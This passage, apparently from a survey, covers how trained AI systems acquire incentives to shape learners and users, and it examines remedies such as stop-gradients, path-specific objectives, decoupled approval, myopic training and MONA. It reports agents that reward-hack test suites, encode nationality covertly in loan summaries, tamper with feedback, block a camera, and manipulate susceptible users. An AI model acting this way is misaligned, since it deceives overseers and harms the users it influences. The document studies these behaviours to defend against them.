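LookAhead still lets the system act on a forecast of the learner's update, and this alone can shift the outcome. Suppose both riders in the tandem game start by pushing at 1, which is too hard. Two naive learners would back off equally and finish at 0.5 each, with losses of zero. A LookAhead system expects the learner to back off, so it backs off less.

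How much less depends on the learning rate that the system assumes for the learner, which *COLA* calls the look-ahead rate. If the system assumes a rate of $\eta$, its gradient with the update detached is $2(1-2\eta)(s-1)$. With both riders' true learning rates still at 0.1, the final losses are:

| Rate the system assumes | System's final loss | Learner's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 0 | 0 |
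| 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −3 | 3 |

Even when the stop-gradient works as intended, the system doesn't move at all at an assumed rate of 0.5, and the learner makes the whole concession. Above 0.5, the system pushes harder while the learner retreats.

If both riders start at 0 and need to push harder, every sign in the table reverses, because the system predicts that the learner will push harder and holds back. So forecasting doesn't consistently favour the system, and nothing in the gradient rewards the system when it does.

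An outer loop that tunes the assumed rate could supply that reward. Suppose a developer tries the four rates in the table on runs that begin with both riders at 1, and keeps the one that gives the system the lowest final loss. The developer would keep 0.75, because it makes the learner concede most. Hutter similarly treats the assumed rate as part of the strategy of whoever deploys the agent. A developer who wants the remedy to keep working should choose the rate that best predicts the learner, without considering the system's own results.

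A related case is a system whose predictions influence what they predict. Consider a music service that predicts the probability $p$ that a user will come to like jazz. Suppose the user is so suggestible that the true probability $q$ becomes whatever the service predicts. The service trains its model to minimise the expected squared error,

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

With $q=p$, this equals $p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model that optimises through its effect on the user therefore gains by making the user's taste completely predictable, in either direction. With a stop-gradient on $q$, the derivative is $2(p-q)$, which is zero when the prediction matches the outcome, so the gradient doesn't push a user at 0.5 towards either extreme.

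*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) proves a general version of this result for scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. With the stop-gradient, training settles on predictions that are accurate once the system has made them. The system no longer selects among these predictions to improve its score, which makes it safer. But it still influences the outcome, and it might settle on a prediction that is bad for the user, depending on where training began and on the details of the procedure.

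### Shaping without a predicted update

A developer can apply a stop-gradient only to a quantity that the code computes. In the systems above, the code computes the learner's next step, and the developer detaches the result. Other training methods produce the same incentive through different quantities, so detaching only the predicted update will miss them.

A system can model the learner's final response instead of its next step. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) studies a leader that differentiates through a follower's best response. In the tandem game, the learner's best response to $x$ is $1-x$. Substituting this into the system's loss gives $1-2x$, so the system can lower its loss without limit by increasing $x$. The developer can again prevent this by detaching the best response, but they have to know that the loss includes it.

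Shaping can also enter the system's gradient through the learner's action values, which are estimates of how much total reward each available action will bring. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner prefers actions with higher values. The system's behaviour affects those values. If the system starts to defect whenever the learner has just defected, defecting becomes worth less to the learner, who will do it less often. LOQA estimates the learner's values from simulated play and differentiates them with respect to the system's parameters. This adds a shaping term to the system's gradient, although the calculation contains no learning step.

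In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Training in the Coin Game, the grid world where agents collect coloured coins, took two hours, compared with eight for a method that differentiates through learning steps. Shorter training gives developers a practical reason to prefer methods that contain no predicted update. LOQA has no predicted parameter update to block, but a stop-gradient on its estimated action values would remove its shaping term.

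Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque and colleagues, leaves even less to detach. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in the same situation. Policy gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Duque and colleagues replace the system's advantage $A^1_t$ at step $t$ with

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

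Here $A^2_t$ is the learner's advantage, $\beta$ reflects how strongly the learner follows its action values, and $\gamma$ discounts distant steps. The sum measures how well the system's interactions with the learner have gone for the system so far.

In a made-up example, an action has an advantage of 0.5 for the system and −1 for the learner, the sum is 2, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. The adjusted advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training makes the action less likely, and the system learns not to harm a partner who has treated it well. If the sum is −2 instead, the adjusted advantage is 1.5, and the system learns to punish.

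Training code already treats advantages as constants, so wrapping them in a stop-gradient would change nothing. The developer has to delete the second term of the formula instead. That term is easy to find when it is labelled, but harder to notice when someone has folded it into a reward calculation. The method also works beyond two-player matrix games. Duque and colleagues tested it in Commons Harvest, where seven agents gather apples that regrow only if enough remain nearby. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, their best agent averaged 1.63, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.94. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula that sums the advantages of any number of other players.

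A developer also cannot rule out shaping by checking that a system preserves Nash equilibria. LookAhead preserves them and LOLA does not, but Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment, which does shape other players, also preserves Nash equilibria.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can shape a learner without a special term if its rewards extend past the point where the learner changes, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' language-model shaper demonstrated. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about predictions. If the music service estimated by trial and error how each prediction affected its total score, its model would again favour users who were certain to like jazz or certain not to.

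Recent work shows that a learner can be shaped even when its parameters don't change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent against many randomly chosen strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agent wasn't told which strategy it faced, so it learned to infer this from the moves and adapt within the game. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, using the first agent's adaptation to push it into cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward.

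The first agent's parameters never changed during this training. It learned only through its memory of the current game, much as a person might learn over a single conversation. The second agent simulated how play would continue and favoured moves that led to higher reward. Its simulations included the first agent's reactions, but it never differentiated through them, so a stop-gradient would have made no difference. To remove the incentive from a system like this, a developer has to change which of the learner's later reactions count towards the system's reward.

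## Scoring outcomes as if the learner had not been changed

The developer of a system that learns by trial and error may have no predicted update to detach, but can still change how the system is scored. Farquhar and colleagues propose a "path-specific objective", which credits the system for what its actions achieve directly and through the outside world, but not for what they achieve by changing the learner.

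The method first divides the state of the world into a delicate part, $z$, such as a user's preferences, and the rest, $s$, which Farquhar and colleagues call robust. They give several reasons why a developer may be unable to write a good reward for $z$. Ranking people's political views might be unethical, or the designers might rank them badly. The reward might be illegal, for instance if a trading system were rewarded for moving a market price. Or the system might be able to alter the mechanism that delivers the reward, so no penalty for doing so could be enforced.

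### How to compute the score

To score an action, the developer goes through four steps:

1. Choose a default for comparison, such as doing nothing.
2. Estimate how the learner's state would develop under the default. This estimate is the baseline.
3. Work out what the action does to the rest of the world, assuming that the system then carries on with its current policy.
4. Add up the rewards, using the outside world from step 3 and the learner from step 2.

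Farquhar and colleagues write the result as

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where $a$ is the action, $\pi$ is the policy for later steps, $\bar a$ is the default, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the series of states the learner would pass through under the default. The learner's tastes still count, so the system has to serve them, but it can't raise its score by choosing them. In the causal diagram, this cuts every arrow from the action to the learner's later states, which leaves no path for a control incentive.

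Showing Bob conspiracy content for three steps earns 100 points if he scores each step as the person he is at the time, and leaving him alone earns 30. If the default is doing nothing, Bob's natural self, the person he would be if left alone, scores every step. The content then scores −300, and leaving him alone still scores 30.

### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the learner's state:

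| Baseline | What the developer assumes | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | The learner develops as they would under some policy the developer trusts | How the learner responds to that policy, well enough to simulate it |
| Assumed drift | The learner's state follows a fixed rule | How the state tends to change without the system |
| Fixed state | The learner stays as they are now | The learner's current state, and that it would change little anyway |

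They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and the other two approximations to it.

A poor estimate may make the system serve tastes that nobody has, but the system still can't raise its score by changing the learner as long as the estimate doesn't respond to its actions. If the developer uses the learner's actual state as the baseline, the ordinary objective returns, along with the incentive to change the learner. This could easily happen gradually. If a company re-estimates its users' "natural" tastes each month from people who already use the product, the baseline will come to include the system's influence.

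### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but trying the short way achieves nothing while a person is standing on the path. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and takes the short way, for a total of 10 points. A path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline scores the agent as if the person stayed on the path, whatever the agent does. Pushing the person aside and taking the short way therefore scores 0, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point.

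If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the baseline for the next decision starts with them in the river. The short way now scores 10, so the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent adapts to changes without causing them for its own benefit. But the objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

They also tried an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, so its ordinary reward averaged 1.43. To compare the agents by a standard that counts the harm, they subtracted 11 points for each push:

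| Agent | Ordinary reward | Reward after the penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in a case this simple, a developer could just train on the penalty. Their method is meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be. The middle column also shows how an outer loop could undo the remedy. A developer who compared the two path-specific agents by ordinary reward would keep the clumsy one, because its accidents increase its reward.

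### The recommendation simulation

For a larger test, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built to study how recommenders change their audience. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type, and a loyalty that determines how often its members visit. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network, which sees only the user's type, chooses the top article. The user then clicks on an article according to their interests.

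Write $W$ for the user type's interest in the top article and $g$ for its loyalty. After each recommendation, the simulation updates both:

$$g\leftarrow g+0.03\,W,\qquad W\leftarrow W+0.003$$

It then rescales the user type's interests to keep their overall size constant, so when interest in one topic grows, interest in the others shrinks. People therefore come to like what they see, and they return more often if they already liked it.

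The network learns only to predict the next click, so any reward for changing users has to come from the outer loop. For the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the algorithm regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. They trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps the algorithm replaced the four least accurate with copies of the four most accurate. A recommender can rank highly because it predicts well or because its users have become more predictable, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

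Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with this selection became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy than those trained without it. Their users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single user type within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with less drift, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the opportunity to influence users. Krueger and colleagues built drift into the simulation and found that selection increased it, even though success was still measured by accuracy.

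Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to alter people's tastes. They changed the score that decided which recommenders survived. Instead of using the interests that users had actually developed, it used baseline interests, which they estimated in three ways:

- For the trusted policy, they simulated how interests would develop if users received random recommendations.
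- For the assumed drift, they made each user type's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.
- For the fixed state, they kept the interests that users had at the start.

Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the trusted policy reduced it slightly more. Accuracy stayed comparable, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, eventually produced more drift in this setting.

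However, the path-specific objective didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders kept showing people the same topics, which sped up the drift whether or not the objective rewarded it.

### When side effects do the harm

The method therefore makes a system safe only if the learner's state is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

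They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people are already exposed to influences in many directions. But they also describe how that could fail. If the articles that most interest someone, given their present views, are also the ones most likely to radicalise them, a recommender with a path-specific objective would still choose those articles because they suit the person's baseline tastes. The person would be radicalised even though the objective did not reward it.

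A single harmful example can show that a state is unstable, but a developer can establish stability only to a degree, through testing, because it depends on which actions the system is likely to take. Carroll and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that many real domains do not look stable, citing the recommendation simulation as evidence, so their broader test for influence incentives also covers side effects.

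### Reward lock-in

The simplest baseline is to record what the person wants at the start, for example in a frozen model of their preferences, and score every outcome by that. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can lead to "reward lock-in", in which the system keeps people as they were when it learned their preferences.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences. By those preferences, showing him the content scores 100 at each step and doing nothing scores −100, so the system keeps showing it. If he happens to return to his natural state, the system still scores outcomes by the recorded preferences, so it shows him more of the content and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he will probably ask for the same content again.

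The obvious improvement is to use the preferences Bob would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "natural shifts reward" and match it to Farquhar and colleagues' method. Whether it frees Bob depends on when the forecast starts:

| Preferences used for scoring | While Bob is a conspiracy theorist | If he returns to his natural state by chance |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the start | Keeps showing the content | Shows the content and turns him back |
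| His current preferences, updated at each step | Keeps showing the content | Leaves him alone |
| A forecast without the system, made once at the start | Shows the content once, then stops | Leaves him alone |
| The same forecast, restarted from his current state at each step | Keeps showing the content | Leaves him alone |

Without the system, Bob would be a conspiracy theorist at the first step and his natural self from then on. Under a single forecast over three steps, showing the content once and then stopping therefore scores best, at 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But if the system makes a new forecast at each step, each forecast starts from Bob as he is at that step. The system then always chooses the action that a conspiracy theorist would want, which keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist. A developer can avoid this by starting the forecast before the system began to influence Bob and letting it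 run, but the forecast is likely to become less reliable the longer it runs.

Even a correct forecast can lead the system to harm someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but won't pursue it unless his AI assistant pushes him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Without the assistant he would stay ambitious, so a natural-shifts objective scores every step by the ambitious Derek's standards. The best policy under this objective is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10. The score excludes his misery because it depends on how he has changed, and it excludes any gain from making him easier to please for the same reason.

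This remedy can also make a system less helpful. If a tutoring program's developer treats everything about the student as delicate, the program receives no reward for teaching. The developer can instead treat the student's tastes as delicate and their skill as robust, much as Farquhar and colleagues separated interests from loyalty. That requires an ethical judgement about which changes the system may pursue.

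Acceptable and unacceptable influence sometimes affect the same variable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a system that a human overseer can stop, and notes that good conduct and manipulation both affect the overseer's decision through what the overseer observes. Cutting every path through those observations would also remove the reward for behaving well, so the developer needs to cut only the path by which the system alters the observations directly and leave the one that runs through its conduct. This works only if the causal diagram shows the two paths separately.

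### Why experiments can't supply the score

Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone, including randomised trials, generally can't identify the path-specific score beyond a single time step.

Suppose Alice's assistant stocks her kitchen with biscuits. The biscuits affect how she rates tonight's dinner, and over several weeks they also change her tastes. The score should include the first effect but not the second. To compute it, we need to know how Alice would rate dinner in a kitchen full of biscuits if she had the tastes she would have developed without them. A trial can't observe this directly, because people with the assistant have tastes changed by the biscuits, and people without it don't have the biscuits in their kitchens.

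In a simulation, the developer can run both histories and combine them. Outside a simulation, the developer has to add assumptions about how the two histories relate, and in some cases these assumptions give only a range for the score. The developer also has to decide which variables to include in the causal diagram, and to measure things that people may not report accurately, such as their beliefs. The favourable results from the recommendation simulation therefore come from a setting where the hardest part of the method is much easier than it would be outside a simulation.

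### Decoupled approval

One special case avoids modelling the learner. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a system that learns from a supervisor's approval of its actions and might learn to tamper with that approval, for example by changing the supervisor's preferences. To prevent this, the paper proposes that the system draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The system carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and is trained only on that answer.

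Suppose a good answer deserves 1 point and flattery deserves 0, but flattery puts the user in such a good mood that they add 10 points to whatever they judge next. With ordinary feedback, flattery gets 10 and the good answer gets 1. If the system instead uses decoupled approval and flatters half the time, the user's mood adds an average of 5 points to both scores. The good answer then gets 6 and flattery gets 5, so training favours the good answer.

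The general argument takes one line. Let $k$ be the action the system asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the approval it deserves, and $c$ the distortion caused by the action the system carried out. The average policy update is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The distortion does not depend on $k$, so it drops out of the expected gradient because $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ averages to zero under the policy. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the feedback mechanism is the delicate state, and the baseline is another draw from the system's own policy.

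Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, which the agent can change by pushing the blocks.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could tamper with | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
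| True rewards, out of its reach | 6% | 14.8 |

With decoupling, the agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain by doing so. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could judge actions the system never took.

The proof also assumes that tampering shifts the approval of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise approval specifically for themselves. Changes in preference are often like this. Conspiracy content makes Bob like conspiracy content and dislike being left alone, but it doesn't make him approve more of everything.

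In Bob's case, decoupling helps only if the system starts out showing the content rarely enough. Suppose each round starts with Bob in his natural state, and he judges the query after the system's action has affected him. Without decoupling, showing the content scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, so training always favours showing it. With decoupling, if the system shows the content with probability $p$, the average scores are $200p-100$ for showing it and $10-110p$ for doing nothing. Showing the content scores higher once $p$ exceeds about 0.35. A system that starts below that level therefore learns to do nothing, and one that starts above it learns to show the content every time.

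## Rewarding only the current step or episode

A myopic objective counts only the reward from the current step or episode. Unlike scoring outcomes as if the learner had not changed, it does not require estimating what the unchanged learner would be like, which nobody has observed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $t$ with the reward at that step and with the rewards that follow:

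$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Setting the discount $\gamma$ to zero leaves only the current reward $r_t$ in the objective. If the learner updates after step $t$, the update can affect only $r_{t+1}$ and later rewards, which don't count towards the action that caused the update. The developer doesn't have to model the learner or decide which parts of the learner's mind are delicate.

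### Where the boundary has to fall

Bob, who hates conspiracy content until it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, shows how much the cut-off matters. If he scores each step as the person he is when it begins, the totals are:

| Steps counted | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him the content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influencing Bob raises the total score once the score covers more than two steps. More generally, suppose that influencing someone loses $c$ points at the first step, compared with leaving them alone, and gains $g$ points at each later one. Influence then raises the total when the number of steps exceeds $1+c/g$, which for Bob is $1+110/90$, or about 2.2. Developers seldom know $c$ or $g$ for real users, so a limit of five or fifty steps is a guess. A limit of one step removes the incentive to influence however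 large $g$ is, provided $c$ is positive.

Even a one-step limit fails to prevent manipulation if the person rates the content after it has changed them. Suppose Bob rates the content after it has converted him. He gives it 100 points, against 10 for being left alone, and the system receives the 100 points within a single step. Carroll and colleagues call scoring by the person's last state "final reward" and point out that it makes manipulating Bob optimal even at a horizon of one. The cutoff for reward has to come before the learner's update can affect the rating, and a short horizon doesn't guarantee that.

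A per-episode limit counts all reward up to the end of a unit such as a conversation or a game. It removes the gain from changing the learner only if the learner updates between episodes, not during them. Software learners often update only between episodes, as the naive learners in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments did. But people learn during a conversation. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, the selfish trustee built up trust and exploited it within a single episode. If each round had been rewarded separately, the trustee would have had no reason to build trust, but also no reason to repay anyone, since every unit it sent back lowered its earnings for that round.

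### What a shorter horizon removes and adds

Researchers have disagreed about whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon. Krueger and colleagues favoured myopic systems, whereas YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by separating three effects.

First, a shorter horizon prevents some kinds of influence. If talking someone into a belief takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes can't finish within one episode.

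Second, a shorter horizon gives the system less time to recover the reward it gives up to influence the person, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues consider a deterministic setting where a person has two possible cognitive states and the change from one to the other is irreversible. They prove that if some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy earns without it, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. The system gives up reward once to make the change, then gains from it at every later step.

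The third effect is the opposite, since a shorter horizon can encourage influence by leaving out the reward that influence later loses. In a version of Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example with made-up numbers, clickbait earns 3 points from a trusting user and honest news earns 2, but a user who has fallen for clickbait gives only 1 point a step from then on. A recommender that counts only one step serves clickbait. One that counts two steps serves news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 points, while starting with clickbait earns at most 4.

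The best policy for an episode of any length is to serve news until the last step and then clickbait, much as the trustee returned nothing in its last round. A per-episode limit therefore makes the system as short-sighted at the end of every episode as a per-step limit would. Carroll and colleagues contrast this with a horizon that moves forward with the system. A recommender that looks two steps ahead and replans at each step never reaches its last step, so it keeps serving news.

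A one-step score also works badly for Derek, who wants to be a poet but will hate being one. His ambitious self approves of being pushed into poetry, and the score doesn't count his later misery. If it added up his reactions over a longer period, the best policy would be to leave him alone.

Influence can also be the best policy only at intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit runs down. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, it is best at every odd horizon and no even one, though they think such cases are very unlikely in practice.

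Real systems have many kinds of influence available to them, each worthwhile over its own range of horizons. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it worthwhile for the system to foster addiction, which takes longer to establish. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Long-term metrics bring the horizon back

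Developers can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but based on predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find.

For example, suppose a recommender predicts Bob's total score over the rest of a three-step session and takes whichever action has the higher prediction. Suppose its logs also include some occasions when Bob saw the content by chance.

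1. The original recommender leaves Bob alone. In its logs, showing him the content at the start earns −100, then −100 because the converted Bob gets nothing, then 10. That makes −190, against 30 for leaving him alone. But the logs also show that a Bob who is already converted gives higher scores when he gets more content.
2. After retraining, the recommender leaves natural Bob alone and feeds converted Bob.
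3. In the new logs, showing natural Bob the content earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. After the next retraining, the recommender converts him.

The recommender makes each choice to maximise a single predicted number and never plans a sequence of actions. The relevant horizon is the longest one in any metric the system predicts. Carroll and colleagues add that, in real recommenders, good predictions are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and other filters re-rank the results. They leave open how far these complications weaken the effect.

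### MONA

A system rewarded for one step at a time has no incentive to take a first step whose benefit comes later. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses an overseer to supply the missing foresight. It targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

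Training with MONA goes as follows:

1. The system takes one step, such as one turn of dialogue.
2. The environment supplies any immediate reward, $r^I$.
3. The overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be for what comes later, without observing what actually follows. This judgement is the approval, $r^A$.
4. Training treats the step as a complete episode and reinforces it according to $r^I+r^A$.

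If a plan works for reasons that the overseer doesn't understand, its first step earns no extra approval, so training doesn't reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion to prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the result of its current step, and on the reward and approval for that step, but not on later states or rewards.

They tested this in three environments. In two of them, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, took two steps per task. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether reward from the second step also reinforced the first.

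In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. This agent earned less training reward but did better on held-out tests that neither agent had written.

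In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4 with or without the swap.

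The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Longer optimisation horizons made this hack more common. Training with MONA also removed the hack from an agent that always hacked at the start.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the main contrast using the original team's released data. Those results used exact approval, computed from a policy known to behave well. Heath then replaced it with approval from classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice.

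| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and the agent usually failed at the task, which Heath also attributes to too little training. An agent that has barely learned to push a box may not have found the hack yet.

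### When the approver is the person being shaped

None of these experiments includes a human who learns. The agents exploited a test suite, a written summary and a camera, so the results apply to people only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for slow influence, because shaping someone over several steps has the same structure as a multi-step hack: one action changes the person and a later one collects the reward.

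The analogy fails when the person being shaped also gives the approval. Suppose Alice asks an assistant for help with eating well and approves or disapproves of each reply. Under MONA, the assistant gains nothing today from lowering her standards for next month, but it can still gain from a reply that soothes her worries before she rates it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

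In the variant of their loan experiment that comes closest to this problem, they replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the model. The copy made the loan decision from the summary, and the resulting score served as approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries did not state. The copy was never updated, so it did not learn, but the agent could influence its decisions, and those decisions determined the reward. A user who rates advice a week after following it would have much the same role.

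Having someone other than Alice approve the replies can reduce the problem. A dietitian could review her conversations and judge whether each reply is likely to help her. A plausible reply might mislead the dietitian too, but soothing Alice would raise the score only if the dietitian thought it was good for her.

Rewarding only the current step doesn't prevent flattery, because flattery can earn reward immediately. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is already roughly myopic, and chatbots trained this way still tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the problems that MONA can't solve, and recommend combining MONA with better methods for judging individual steps. Carroll and colleagues add that a chatbot can infer something of the user's state of mind and tailor its reply to it within a single step.

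Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated more serious manipulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on thumbs-up-style feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem. Further safety training, and filtering the training data with another model as judge, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. But if a susceptible user gives the thumbs-up in the same conversation as the manipulation,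 a model rewarded only for the current conversation would still be rewarded for manipulating them.

### The dispute over myopic training

Some researchers want myopic training for reasons besides preventing influence on users. Heath connects it with work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on systems that might behave well during training to pursue other goals afterwards. Such a system gives something up now for a later gain, and myopic training doesn't reward doing so.

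Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) questions this approach. One of his concerns, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, is that a system trained myopically may still learn to optimise towards goals within its own reasoning. They largely agree. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a system won't attempt them, and a model whose developers have given it a lasting character might do so for reasons other than reward. Even so, the training objective no longer rewards the system for changing the learner later.

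Another objection is that MONA makes systems less capable. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. But they argue that the loss is smaller than it sounds. They prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting position, MONA performs at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, and it can do better. They also think accepting the loss is worthwhile only where developers can't trust their measure of success, and in Go they could trust it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring and correcting bad behaviour would be enough.

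Approval can restore the long-term incentives that the myopic objective removed. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect, MONA finds an optimal policy for the original long-term objective. They offer this as evidence that MONA can be competitive, but it also means that MONA with this kind of approval will find a manipulative policy if the long-term objective favors manipulation. Suppose Bob's overseer approves each action according to an accurate forecast of Bob's later ratings. Over three steps, showing him the content earns −100 now plus 200 in approval, for a total of 100, while leaving him alone earns 10 plus 20, for a total of 30. The system therefore converts him, as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning.

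Farquhar and colleagues answer that approval should depend on whether the overseer finds the plan good, and as little as possible on outcomes. They rank methods of producing approval by safety. In the safer methods, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, or predicts the action's value without observing what the system does next. In less safe methods, the overseer delegates the forecast to a stronger predictor or runs the plan in a simulator. In the least safe method, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In Bob's case, the overseer has to judge whether turning him into a conspiracy theorist is good for him, and give no weight to how much he will enjoy the content afterwards.

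## Penalising measured change in the learner

A developer can leave the task reward as it is, including whatever the system gains from changing the learner, and charge the system for the change. The idea comes from research on side effects, where the usual example is a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of these penalties. Applied to a learner, it is

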